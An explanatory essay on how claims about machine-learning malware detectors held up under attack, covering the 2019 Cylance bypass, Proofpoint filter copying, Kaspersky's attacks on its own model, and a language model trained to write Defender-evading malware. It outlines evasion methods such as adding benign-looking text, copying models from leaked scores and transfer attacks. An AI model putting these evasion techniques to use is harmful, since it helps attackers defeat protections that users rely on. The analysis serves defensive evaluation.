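# How robustness claims for machine-learning security products held up under independent attack, and what that implies for AI developers' safety claims

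## What machine-learning security products do and what their makers claim

Endpoint products are security programs that run on a computer and block or report attacks on it. Antivirus software is the oldest kind. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) also records what programs do on the machine, so that security staff can investigate later. For decades antivirus relied mainly on signatures, which are fingerprints of malicious files that somebody has already found and examined. Malware authors responded by mass-producing slightly changed copies, each of which needed a new signature. Since the mid-2010s vendors have sold machine learning as the remedy. In a post about the research dataset *EMBER2024* (2025), the US vendor CrowdStrike says machine learning promises to better identify malicious files that nobody has seen before.

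Outsiders have been attacking and testing these products ever since, and much of what they found is public. Their findings are also relevant to the newer question of how much to trust an AI developer's safety claim when no third party has checked it.

### How a static detector reaches a verdict

A static detector classifies a file by its contents, without running it. Vendors keep their detectors secret, but *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a complete public example, with data on 3.2 million files and the trained models.

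Their software first computes numbers, known as features, that describe the file. It computes 2,568 of them for a Windows program. Some record the file's size, how random its bytes look and how often each byte value occurs. Others record which of 76 text patterns appear in the file, the layout given in its header, and whether its digital signature has oddities such as a certificate that its owner issued to itself.

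A model then turns the features into a score. The EMBER2024 model consists of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Training adds 500 trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Each of the 2.6 million training files is labeled malicious or harmless, and training selects questions that separate the two groups' scores.

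The last step is to compare the model's score with a threshold. If x is the file, φ(x) its features and f the model, the detector flags the file when f(φ(x)) ≥ τ, where the vendor chooses τ. Lowering τ raises both the detection rate (the share of malicious files flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless files flagged). *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) repeats the figures for the original 2018 EMBER model, a detection rate of about 93% at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 98.2% at 1%. A buyer therefore learns very little from a detection rate given without its false positive rate.

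### Why false alarms matter so much

Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, an organisation with a million harmless files on its computers would get 1,000 false alarms, each of which could block a program that someone needs. If those computers also held 1,000 malicious files, the original EMBER model would catch about 930 of them at this setting, and more than half of its alarms would be false. If the vendor chose the 1% setting, the model would catch 982 malicious files, 52 more, but it would raise 10,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

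Vendors consider even the 0.1% setting far too loose. Kaspersky warns in its white paper *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* (copyright 2021) that a single false positive in a million harmless files can have serious consequences, and gives removing an operating-system driver as an example of a devastating mistake. Trizna (2026), in *Behavioral machine learning methods for adversarially robust threat detection at operational constraints*, reaches the same one-in-a-million limit because of the volume of data that live endpoints send in.

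So vendors set lenient thresholds, and their products block a file only if it looks very bad. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes an attack that got through as a result. On 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded a new piece of ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment. Microsoft's cloud model gave it an 81.6% probability of being malware, but the default setting required 90%, to avoid false alarms, so the ransomware ran. Eight more users fell victim before Microsoft's systems finished running the file in isolation and rescored it at 90.7%. Fourteen minutes after the first download, the product blocked the file for a tenth user. Microsoft noted that customers willing to accept more false alarms could choose a stricter setting, which might have saved the first victim. An attacker can therefore evade such a product by bringing a malicious file's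 score below the threshold, even if the file still looks suspicious.

The other common protection against false alarms is a list of trusted files, or allowlist. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) call allowlists essential because false alarms lose vendors money and damage their reputation. Kaspersky also does not apply its two-stage file model to groups of similar files that contain too many popular harmless programs, and leaves those groups to other detection technologies.

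### The other layers of an endpoint product

A static detector is one of several detection components, or engines, in a security product. Ponte and colleagues reconstruct the usual arrangement of these engines from what vendors disclose, and outsiders can only infer the rest. The product first checks a file against signatures and an allowlist, which takes hundredths of a second. If neither gives a verdict, the static detector scores the file in a fraction of a second. In the version that Ponte and colleagues built, the static detector passes files that score below a low threshold and blocks those that score above a high one. It sends the rest to a slower stage, which runs each file in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and judges its behaviour. This stage can take several seconds per file, so the faster checks come first.

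Commercial products have more parts than this. Microsoft's documentation for Defender, the antivirus that comes with Windows, lists well over a dozen engines. Some run on the computer itself, including small models that decide within milliseconds, a monitor that watches running programs for suspicious sequences of actions, and a memory scanner. Others run in Microsoft's cloud, to which the computer sends an unknown file or a description of it. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a final decision there that combines the models' outputs with file-reputation and allowlist rules. Behaviour monitoring covers what static detectors cannot, since some malware unpacks or downloads its harmful part only once it is running.

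Test results for a single engine may not hold for the product that contains it. Evasion means changing a malicious file so that it still works but the detector classifies it as harmless. A bypass is a demonstrated evasion of a named, deployed product. Evading one engine does not prove a bypass, because another layer of the product may still catch the file. Ponte and colleagues point out that testing a single engine can make a product look weaker than it is, because earlier layers may make the attacker's changes less effective. It can also make the product look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can concentrate on the few files that get past every layer.

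### Three claims that marketing merges

Vendors make three different claims about their detectors, often in the same sentence.

The simplest claim is about accuracy on a fixed sample set. Someone collects malicious and harmless files, runs the product on them and counts how many it classifies correctly. Elastic made this kind of claim in 2026 when it advertised that its product had caught everything in a malware test by the laboratory AV-Comparatives. The laboratory also rated the product's false alarms on less common files "High".

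A claim about future malware is harder to support. A fair test is to train the model on older files and measure it on newer ones, as Joyce and colleagues did. Their model, trained on 52 weeks of files, detected 94.48% of the malicious files from the following 12 weeks at a 1% false positive rate. But most new malware comes from families that already exist, so the researchers also tested the model on 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training data, and on 6,315 files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged at first. On a scale where 1 means that every malicious file scores above every harmless one, the model got 0.997 on the ordinary test files, 0.899 on the new families and 0.572 on the files that all the products had initially missed.

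The first drop is partly an artefact, because this measure falls when malicious files are scarce, and they made up half of the ordinary test but only about 1% of the test on new families. Scarcity cannot explain the second drop, since the missed files were more numerous and were tested against the same harmless files, so the missed files were harder to detect. Detection can also get worse as a model ages. Kaspersky's white paper charts a simple test model whose detection rate declines over the months after training.

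A robustness claim is a seller's statement that a product keeps working when an attacker is actively trying to defeat it. This differs from a claim to detect future malware, whose writers may never have heard of the product. An adapting attacker tries a file, sees that the product catches it, changes the file and tries again. Even the hard files in EMBER2024 do not measure robustness, because nobody altered them in response to that model's verdicts.

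Current marketing combines measured detection rates with promises about future threats. Arctic Wolf's 2026 sales page, *Aurora Endpoint Security*, advertises "Zero-day threat prevention with a 99% true positive rate" for a product formerly called CylanceProtect. A true positive rate is a detection rate on a particular set of files, and "zero-day" refers to threats that are unknown until they strike. The phrase therefore attaches a number from a fixed sample to a promise about the future. Arctic Wolf doesn't identify the sample or give a false positive rate beside the number. The product's earlier maker, Cylance, also made strong claims. Around 2019, CrowdStrike cited "99.5 percent detection rates" in public tests next to a statement that its engine had blocked notorious outbreaks without any updates, though the same page also warned buyers not to rely on machine learning alone.

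The Slovak vendor ESET explicitly claims robustness. *Artificial Intelligence at ESET* (Jánošík, Kubovič and colleagues, 2026) says that the company's engineers choose approaches "proven to be robust against adversarial manipulation". It does not specify which attacks this covers, what changes an attacker may make, or how often the attacks fail. The brochure also promises detection of "never-before-seen threats", a claim about future malware, and reports that ESET retrains its model every week. Weekly retraining helps against drift but does less against an attacker who can test files against the current model.

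Microsoft's Defender documentation makes a shorter robustness claim, referring to "adversary-hardened monotonic models". "Monotonic" at least names a mechanism, which is easier to judge once robustness is defined.

### Detection rate and robust detection rate

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) defines robustness relative to a set of changes, M, that an attacker can make to a program without breaking it. A detector is robust against M if no change in M, or series of such changes, can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one.

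No practical detector manages this for every file, so it is useful to measure how often one does. The ordinary detection rate, D, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags in their original form. The robust detection rate, R, is the share for which the detector flags the original and every working altered version that M allows. A file with even one missed version does not count toward R, because an attacker needs only one.

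Take 1,000 malicious files. The detector flags 990, so D is 99%. Attackers then go to work on those 990 and find, for 600 of them, a version that still runs and that the detector misses. That leaves 390 files, and R is 39%. The evasion rate E, the share of files detected at first that the detector misses after changes, is 600/990, or about 61%. The three numbers fit together:

R = D × (1 − E) = 0.99 × (1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.39

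A vendor could print "99% detection" on the box of this product and be telling the truth.

Any such figure is a ceiling, because a file that attackers failed to beat may still be beatable. More patient attackers might push the 39% down. R is also meaningless unless M is stated. Research on image recognition usually limits the attacker to changes too small for a person to notice. Gimenez and colleagues explain that this limit makes no sense for malware, because the victim never looks at the program's bytes and the attacker can change as many as he likes as long as the program still works.

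A monotonic model's score never falls when a feature rises. If the changes in M can raise a file's features but never lower them, no permitted change can lower the score, so a file over the threshold stays over it. Gimenez and colleagues prove this, and also that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one applied to suitably processed features. The guarantee covers only the changes in M, and it restricts which features the model can use. Their own hand-picked set has 40 features, compared with thousands in EMBER, and their experiments show a trade-off between robustness and detection.

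Kaspersky uses a monotonic network in its behaviour engine and claims that malware cannot evade the engine by adding innocent activity to its harmful actions. That claim is specific enough for an outsider to test. The term "adversary-hardened" is much harder to test without a list of what was changed.

CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) is franker than most vendor writing and concedes that machine learning "is not infallible". The company trained its models on malware that its own tools had altered, and in an experiment detection rose from 80% to 90% at the same false positive rate. That gain is worthwhile, but it was measured on a fixed set of files. The experiment did not test whether an attacker could keep changing a file until the improved model missed it.

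### Kinds of attack

How far an attack test can lower R depends on what the attackers know and what they target. In a white-box attack they can see the model's internals, including its structure and learned weights. In a black-box attack they see only what the detector returns, such as a verdict or a score. In an adaptive attack they tailor their method to how the defence under test works. In a transfer attack they build the altered file against one model, often a public one, and try it on another.

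These categories overlap. An adaptive attack can be white-box or black-box, and a transfer attack is a common black-box method when the target allows few attempts. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability under separate headings. Outsiders who test commercial products mostly work black-box, because vendors do not publish their models. But Ponte and colleagues consider it plausible that an attacker could extract a static model, because vendors install such models on customers' machines.

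Transfer attacks, which use files built to fool a different model, are usually the easiest of these tests to pass. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that files altered to beat one detector were generally less effective against others. A product that stops such files has passed an easier test than the one it will face from an attacker who targets it directly.

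## The Cylance bypass of 2019

The best-documented direct attack on a single endpoint product became public in July 2019. It targeted CylancePROTECT, made by Cylance, a US company that had built its business on machine learning. BlackBerry had bought Cylance earlier that year.

### Predicting attacks years ahead

Cylance claimed that its software could stop malware that nobody had written yet. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, quotes the company's promise to predict attacks "weeks, months, or even years ahead of a campaign", which Cylance called its "Predictive Advantage". If the claim held, customers would also need updates less, which would help organisations that struggle to keep thousands of computers current.

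The main evidence was SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), a commissioned test. In such a test, the seller pays an outside laboratory to run it and may decide whether to publish the results. SE Labs, a London testing company, took a model that Cylance had built in May 2015, disconnected it from the internet so that it could not update, and exposed it to malware that had appeared since. The laboratory used 45 malicious files, five from each of nine notorious families, including WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017.

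The old model stopped 43 of the 45, or 95.6%. SE Labs also checked for false alarms by downloading 50 popular programs and visiting 50 popular websites, and counted none. The product did quarantine one spreadsheet viewer, but that program came bundled with code that many users would not want.

For each malicious file the laboratory then worked out a lead time:

predictive advantage = date when anyone first saw the file − date when Cylance built the model

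The lead times ran from 11 to 33 months and averaged 25.

There is good reason to believe these results. Cylance paid for the test and chose the models, but SE Labs collected the malware itself and gave Cylance the files only afterwards. That precaution mattered because Cylance had quarreled over test samples in 2016 and 2017. SE Labs checked the model's age from its digital signature. It also ran the same attacks against three later Cylance models, with similar results.

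Cylance claimed far more in its marketing than the test had shown. Cylance (2018) announced that it could protect customers from "threats which will not exist for years to come" and called this the test's "conclusive result". It added that customers could have gone without updates for over two years and still been protected from every family tested, but it did not mention the two files that got through. An infographic from Cylance (2019) put the lead times on a timeline of famous attacks and stated that users "were safe" each time. In a white paper, BlackBerry (2019) presented the average lead time as a general property of the product, stating that the software on average "blocks emerging threats 25 months before they are first detected".

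The test does not support that sentence. For a blocked file, the lead time depends only on the dates of the model and the attack, which SE Labs and Cylance set when they chose the model and the files. The 25 months are the average gap between May 2015 and the attacks in the sample. If SE Labs had picked files that were a year older, a model that blocked them equally well would have scored 13 months. SE Labs' tables list a lead time for all 45 files, including the two that the product missed. The measure of detection is 43 files blocked out of 45, and even that is weaker evidence than it looks, because five related files from one family are not five independent trials.

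### Why the result did not cover an adaptive attacker

SE Labs ran a reasonable test of a claim about future malware, but nobody in the test was trying to defeat Cylance's model. SE Labs noted that malware authors alter their files during a campaign, partly to evade detection. But those authors had many products to evade, and SE Labs did not change any file in response to the model's verdicts. Cylance's summary of the method mentioned "lab-generated variations" of public malware, whereas SE Labs described all the variants as found in the wild. Even lab-generated variations would have been an adaptive attack only if somebody had used the model's verdicts to design them.

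SE Labs therefore learned nothing about the evasion rate, so a detection rate of 95.6% is compatible with any rate from zero to 95.6% against malware altered to evade detection.

Cylance's most advertised feature, a model that could run for long periods without updates, could help an adaptive attacker. If a model goes two years without an update, anyone who finds a weakness in it has up to two years to use it. Customers could get a new model sooner than that. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance retrained about every six months, but users needed to update only if they wanted the latest improvements.

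### What Skylight Cyber found

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, two executives of a Sydney security company, carried out the attack and described it in Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!*, published on 18 July 2019. They wrote that they were "not AI experts". Ashkenazy later said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, bypass and write-up had together taken about a week. He said the pair had wanted a respected product that relied almost wholly on machine learning. They had also tried to obtain CrowdStrike's product, but Cylance's was easier to get. They therefore chose their target partly for convenience, and the result cannot show whether Cylance was weaker than its rivals.

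Ashkenazy and Zini studied their copy until they understood how the engine scored files, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. They started with only what any customer receives and gained something close to white-box access. This supports the view of Ponte and colleagues that an attacker could extract a model from a customer's machine.

The weakness they found was that the model gave great weight to text inside a file. Text typical of harmless software counted in the file's favour, so much so that adding enough of it outweighed all the signs of malice. In simplified form, the score was

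S = H − M

where H is the weight of the harmless-looking signs and M the weight of the malicious ones. The real model was a neural network with about 7,000 features, so it did not literally subtract one sum from another, but it failed in the same way. Lowering M usually means rewriting the malware, which takes skill and has to be done afresh for each program. Skylight raised H instead and left the malicious code alone, so a single method worked on hundreds of different files. This is the route that a monotonic model closes off.

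Ashkenazy told Vice he thought the bias arose because Cylance had been getting false alarms on some legitimate software and had overcorrected. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, did not dispute the general idea. He said that a model learns the attributes of good files in training, and "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". If they were right, Cylance's effort to prevent false alarms had made the bypass possible.

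Before the text was added, a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, scored −852. Skylight credited Cylance for detecting this copy, which it reckoned more than half of competing products would have missed. Adding the text raised the score to +999.

Skylight then tried the attack on 384 malicious files from online collections. Vice reported that with the first version, about 84% of them escaped detection and the average score rose from −920 to +630. With the best version, the engine rated 340 files (88.54%) as harmless, and the average score reached +750. The engine still flagged the other 44, so its robust detection rate on these files was at most 11.5% (44/384), however high its ordinary detection rate had been.

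These percentages come from the engine's scores, so Skylight also ran altered malware on virtual machines that Cylance was protecting. The malware ran without being stopped, so the attack bypassed the product as well as the engine. But Skylight did not report how many of the 384 files it tested this way, so the 88.54% figure applies only to the engine.

Skylight suspected that the same kind of analysis would succeed against other products that relied heavily on machine learning. It had not tested any, but other researchers have since disclosed bypasses of other products. Martijn Grooten, then editor of the testing publication Virus Bulletin, told Vice that the work was impressive but the result was not surprising. He thought it mostly showed that "you can't rely on AI on its own".

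### How universal the bypass was

Skylight overstated its case too. In the summary of its post, it claimed success against "100% of the top 10 Malware for May 2019", a list compiled by the Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit. Later in the post, it wrote that "almost all of these samples" had gone from extremely malicious to harmless. Both statements could be true if every file passed, one or two of them only narrowly. But if any of the ten was still flagged, the success rate was at most 90%.

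The stronger wording spread more widely. SC Media, a trade publication, reported that the product had missed 100% of the top ten. Skylight also called its method a "universal bypass", although the engine still caught 44 of the 384 files in the larger test. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, uses that label in its entry on the case.

The vendor objected in particular to the word "universal". In its first statement, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed an issue that could bypass "the anti-malware component of the product". In an update on Sunday 21 July, it wrote that the bypass was not universal and affected "one of the anti-malware components" only "in certain circumstances". Its fuller notice to resellers, which the reseller Integrity360 reproduced as *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, used the phrase "limited circumstances".

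The vendor was right that the bypass was not universal. It was also right that the flaw lay in the model, which was only one part of a product that also used signatures and hand-written rules. But Permeh conceded to Vice that the model took precedence in detection, and in Skylight's runs the other components did not correct the model's mistake. A stricter configuration might have done better. The notice advised customers to turn on memory protection and script control in blocking mode, and Skylight did not list which of these options it had enabled.

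The phrase "limited circumstances" is harder to defend, because the bypass had a 50% success rate in the vendor's own testing. That figure appears in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*, a vulnerability note published on 1 August 2019 by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws. The note also gives the researchers' success rate, about 85%, but does not explain the difference, which may reflect different files or a different version of the attack.

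The gap between the two figures makes little practical difference. If an attacker has five malicious programs, each with an independent 50% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. CERT/CC concluded that on either figure an attack would take little effort and even unsophisticated attackers could manage it.

### Whether the fix worked

Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry Cylance announced that it had fixed the scoring in its cloud service and that new software for customers' computers would follow within days. For the fix, the company added checks to the code that extracts features from a file, so that tampered features would not affect the score. It also changed the model to detect when certain features carried a disproportionate share of the weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

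Ashkenazy had expected a proper repair to take longer. He told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly block the specific text Skylight had used, but that attackers would easily get around such a patch. Removing the underlying bias would mean choosing features differently, relying much less on text, retraining the model and validating it thoroughly. Permeh thought that retraining would not take long. The announced fix went beyond blocking specific text, but Cylance published no test results showing how much harder the attack had become.

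CERT/CC expected the patch to stop Skylight's specific text and to make similar attacks take more work. It was unsure whether the patch would stop other easy methods, and it wrote that the features still in the model "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It advised customers to add further layers of protection.

CERT/CC reached this strong judgement by analogy. Cylance's model was a neural network, and researchers had already fooled similar networks in face recognition and in the vision systems of self-driving cars. CERT/CC did not report attacking the patched product, and it acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits an attacker more than the structure of images does. Still, the vendor had removed only the features "most susceptible to tampering", which implies that others were susceptible to some degree.

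In a statement dated 31 July, included in the CERT/CC note, Cylance described the vulnerability as "fully remediated" and said the patch had been automatically deployed to customers. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber updated its post to say that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus. Cylance had told Skylight that it had fixed the enterprise edition, but Skylight could not verify this and asked readers with access to that edition to check.

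These two accounts conflict at least for home users, because the vendor's statement made no exception for them. For the enterprise edition, the public had only the vendor's claim to rely on. Skylight wasn't neutral either, since its reputation depended on the original finding. A retest by someone independent of both companies could have settled the matter.

The usual systems for tracking software flaws were of limited help. CERT/CC gave the Cylance flaw a reference number, VU#489481, but not a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. On 2 August 2019, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability*, that pointed users to CERT/CC's note, the patch and the workarounds.

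The lack of a CVE number can matter because security teams and commercial scanners organise their work around these numbers, and US civilian agencies in effect have to patch only the flaws that have one. Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, the two analysts who wrote the Cylance note, explained this a year later with two colleagues in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). Yet the CVE system suits machine learning badly because it is designed for flaws that somebody can fix and close, and nobody knew how to make a trained model safe from an attacker who understands its defences. If every such model received a number, each case would stay open indefinitely. Some of CERT/CC's analysts preferred to treat the problem as a general category of weakness, with layered defence as the only known remedy.

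The bypass also changed how Cylance described its models. In 2018 the company had told customers that they could have skipped updates for over two years. In its response to the bypass, quoted by CERT/CC, it called its models "living models" that "do require periodic retraining and field servicing when appropriate", and stressed that it was on its sixth generation of models and could adapt quickly. This is a reasonable account of how to defend a detector, but it gives up much of the earlier promise, because customers whose safety depends on prompt repairs have to keep up with updates.

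### The dispute over disclosure

Skylight went to a journalist and published without warning Cylance. Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor first and give it time to prepare a fix. Loeb called Skylight's approach "completely irresponsible" and thought Skylight had gained attention but lost credibility. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* also noted that the vendor had no chance to release a patch beforehand.

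In their defence, Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity that he and Zini "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability, rather a passive bypass". They saw their research as being about the idea of relying on AI alone, with Cylance as the example. They left the most useful details out of the original post, and after publication they gave Cylance the technical information it needed to fix the problem.

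The distinction between the Cylance bypass and an ordinary vulnerability has some basis. An ordinary vulnerability is a mistake in a program that a programmer can correct. Cylance's software was working as written, and the fault lay in what the model had learned. Academic researchers who attack machine-learning models usually publish without telling anybody, partly because a flaw in a general training method has no single owner to notify. Spring and colleagues call this habit "zero notification" and predicted that it would almost certainly clash with the security industry's norms.

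That reason did not apply to Cylance, because one company made the model and could change it. The company had a partial fix within three days of learning about the problem. Giving it a few weeks' notice would have been little trouble for Skylight and would have spared customers a period in which attackers knew that a simple bypass existed. Skylight withheld the details, which reduced the risk to customers but did not remove it, because others could repeat the analysis.

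Skylight's second release is open to a similar objection. On 7 September, Skylight presented the work at a security conference in Sydney and published the details it had withheld in July, while warning in the same update that home users were still exposed. The vendor shares the responsibility, because by then it had had seven weeks to protect those users and had declared the problem solved.

### What became of Cylance

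CylancePROTECT stayed on the market and later did well in laboratory tests. According to BlackBerry's *SE Labs’ 2022 Enterprise Advanced Security Report*, SE Labs gave CylancePROTECT and BlackBerry's EDR product, CylanceOPTICS, a combined AAA rating in 2021 and 2022. BlackBerry reported that the products stopped every threat in the 2022 test before it did damage. Because that test used publicly available hacking attacks against the two products together, it provides little evidence about whether someone could again find a weakness in the model itself.

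In October 2023, BlackBerry cited third-party tests as revealing that the product, by then called CylanceENDPOINT, "blocks 98.9% of all threats" (BlackBerry, 2023). It still attributed the product's performance to its ability to predict how malware would behave, even in a brand-new variant. As with the 25-month figure, the company presented a result on one laboratory's sample as a claim about all threats.

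In December 2024 BlackBerry agreed to sell Cylance's endpoint business to Arctic Wolf, a US security company. BlackBerry's law firm, Morrison Foerster (2024), gave the price as $160 million in cash, subject to adjustments, and about 5.5 million Arctic Wolf shares. Arctic Wolf and BlackBerry (2025) announced on 3 February 2025 that the sale had closed. SC Media compared the $160 million with the $1.4 billion that BlackBerry had paid, but this leaves out the shares. Many things can change the price of a business over six years, and none of the parties attributed the fall to the bypass.

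As Arctic Wolf was entering the endpoint security market, its chief executive, Nick Schneider, said that endpoint products on their own had "failed to live up to the outcomes they have promised for years", SC Media reported. The company now sells the former CylancePROTECT as part of Aurora Endpoint Security.

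## Other public disclosures about deployed products

Machine learning from vendors other than Cylance has also failed under direct attack. Outsiders have beaten an email filter from Proofpoint and the business version of Microsoft Defender, and Kaspersky's own researchers beat a model much like the one in its products. These cases are less well documented than the Cylance bypass. The Proofpoint case lacks a success rate, the Defender case lacks a reply from Microsoft, and Kaspersky did not attack its finished product.

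### Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint, a US company, sells software that filters organisations' email. In 2019 researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security collected scores that the filter disclosed and used them to build a copy of its machine-learning model. They studied the copy to learn what earned an email a favourable score, then wrote malicious emails that received favourable scores from the real filter. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case record from the US nonprofit MITRE, the emails got past the live system.

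The flaw received a CVE number, but Cylance's never did. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) classifies it as an "Incorrect Comparison", a category meant for ordinary programming errors. This poor fit supports Spring and colleagues' view that the CVE system is poorly suited to machine learning.

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected every version of its Email Protection product but rated the severity at only 3.7 out of 10. It pointed out that the copied model belonged to a spam-detection engine that played no part in blocking viruses or other malware. The researchers had copied an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.

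Proofpoint's reply is convincing about which engine was affected, but less so about the consequences. An interim score can still influence a final verdict, and according to MITRE's record, the emails got through. In its severity rating, Proofpoint classified the flaw as a small leak of information, but also marked the attack as working and confirmed, and the remedy as temporary.

Proofpoint responded by advising customers to change the filter's settings so that outsiders would no longer receive the scores, which makes the model harder to copy. It did not announce any change to the model itself, though it claimed that the newer engine "is not susceptible" to this kind of copying. This claim is more useful than most robustness claims because it names the attack. It is also plausible, since a copy of a constantly changing model soon goes out of date, but Proofpoint published no test results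 to support it.

*Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020) reported a 100% success rate in evading Google's filter for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords.

### Kaspersky's attack on its own model

Kaspersky says it attacks its own models as one way to protect them, and it published the results of one such attack in *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021). The target was a static detector that Kaspersky built to be similar to the one in its product and trained on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, the model detected about 60% of the malicious files in the researchers' test collection.

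In a white-box attack, the researchers got about 89% of the detected files past the model. The robust detection rate was therefore at most

R = 0.60 × (1 − 0.89) ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. The evasion rate is almost the same as the 88.54% that Skylight reported for Cylance's engine, but the two teams used different files and attacks, so the match is probably a coincidence. Kaspersky's result is also further from a real bypass. Its researchers worked out how additions to a file would change its features, and they did not report running the altered malware on a protected computer.

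Kaspersky's model resisted ready-made additions better than Cylance's did. The researchers looked for one that would disguise many different files, as Skylight's had, but the best removed only 17% of detections, and a small set removed 25–30%. To reach 89%, an attacker would have had to tailor the changes to each file.

The researchers then tested whether hiding the model would help. They assumed that the model ran on the vendor's servers and that an attacker could scan files and knew how the product computed their features, but could not see the model. They trained substitute models, attacked those, and tried the results on the original. This transfer attack needed more steps than the white-box attack but worked about as well, and sometimes better.

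Kaspersky's transfer attack probably did better than those of Salman and colleagues because its substitute models used the same features as the target, and some were trained on the target's verdicts. An attacker who can scan files freely can therefore make transfer attacks much stronger. Kaspersky's test is better evidence than the Proofpoint case that secrecy gives a model little protection, because Kaspersky measured attacks on the same model with and without knowledge of its internals.

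Most of the defences Kaspersky tried were disappointing. Two ways of retraining the model left it easy to fool. A method for recognising altered files caught half of them but also flagged about 10% of unaltered files. Kaspersky described monotonic networks as resistant by design to this kind of attack but gave no results for one.

Kaspersky concluded that its customers were still safe, because the product combines many kinds of detection and sends difficult cases to human analysts. Its own figures give this some support, since the model alone caught only about 60% of the ordinary malware that the full product caught. But Kaspersky did not report how many of the altered files the other layers would have stopped, so its claim about the whole product remains untested.

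Kaspersky's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the company also attacked the neural network in its spam filter and then deployed protections against the attacks. Kaspersky chose what to test and what to publish, so none of this is third-party verification. Still, a vendor has little reason to exaggerate how badly its own model failed, so the 89% is easier to believe than a flattering figure would be.

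### A language model trained against Microsoft Defender

In 2025 Kyle Avery trained a language model to write malware that could get past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, an EDR product for organisations. Avery works for Outflank, a company that tests its clients' defences by attacking them. In *Training Specialist Models*, the summary of a talk for the Black Hat security conference, he argued that the big AI laboratories neglect such specialised tasks and often forbid them, which leaves an opening for small teams. His model was small for a language model, with 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). He trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts.

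The work took three months and cost about $1,500, according to OODA Loop's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. About 8% of the time, the finished model produced malware that completely evaded Microsoft Defender, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's general-purpose model. OODA Loop gives a rate under 0.5% for DeepSeek's model, but Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* gives 1.1%. Both outlets relied on the same interview in the trade publication Dark Reading, so one of them probably made a mistake. The comparison models all date from 2025 or earlier.

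The 8% is the share of the model's attempts that succeeded, and some of the failures were presumably programs that did not work, so it does not mean that Defender catches 92% of such malware. It is also not directly comparable with Kaspersky's 89%, because that test started from working malware that the detector had caught.

An 8% success rate can also be enough for an attacker who has a copy of the product. One in every 12 or 13 attempts succeeds, and each attempt takes little computing power, so the attacker can test programs in private and use only one that works. OODA Loop considered 8% too unreliable for most unskilled attackers, which is fair if they have no copy of the product to test against.

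Neither outlet reported a reply from Microsoft or a fix. Microsoft makes its boldest claim about evasion on a page for its business partners, where it describes the detections in Defender for Identity, which looks for attacks on user accounts, as "practically impossible for attackers to evade". Avery's result does not contradict that claim, because the attack was on the endpoint product.

Microsoft has also had trouble fixing Defender. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Falls Into a Patch-and-Bypass Cycle*, reported a researcher's claim that an attack called ShieldCrash gets around Microsoft's latest fix, after a series of fixes and bypasses involving two other attacks, RoguePlanet and ShieldBreak. Because the claim is about a failed patch, it isn't evidence of how well Defender's models recognise malware, but it is a good reason for outsiders to test a fix before customers rely on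 it.

### Faster analysis and the end of secrecy

Security products protect customers partly because their detection methods are secret and take attackers time to work out. Language models have shortened that time. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) describes how the US security firm TrustedSec used them to analyse five commercial endpoint products. Work that had taken skilled people weeks now took days. The models mapped each product, summarised its parts and compared versions, while a person checked the output and made the judgement calls. The same approach worked on different vendors' products with only minor changes.

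TrustedSec sells security services, so it benefits when customers worry about the products they already have. It did not name the five products, publish its measurements, or say how many bypasses the analysis produced. But the claim is believable, because Skylight's two researchers needed only about a week to bypass Cylance in 2019 without such help.

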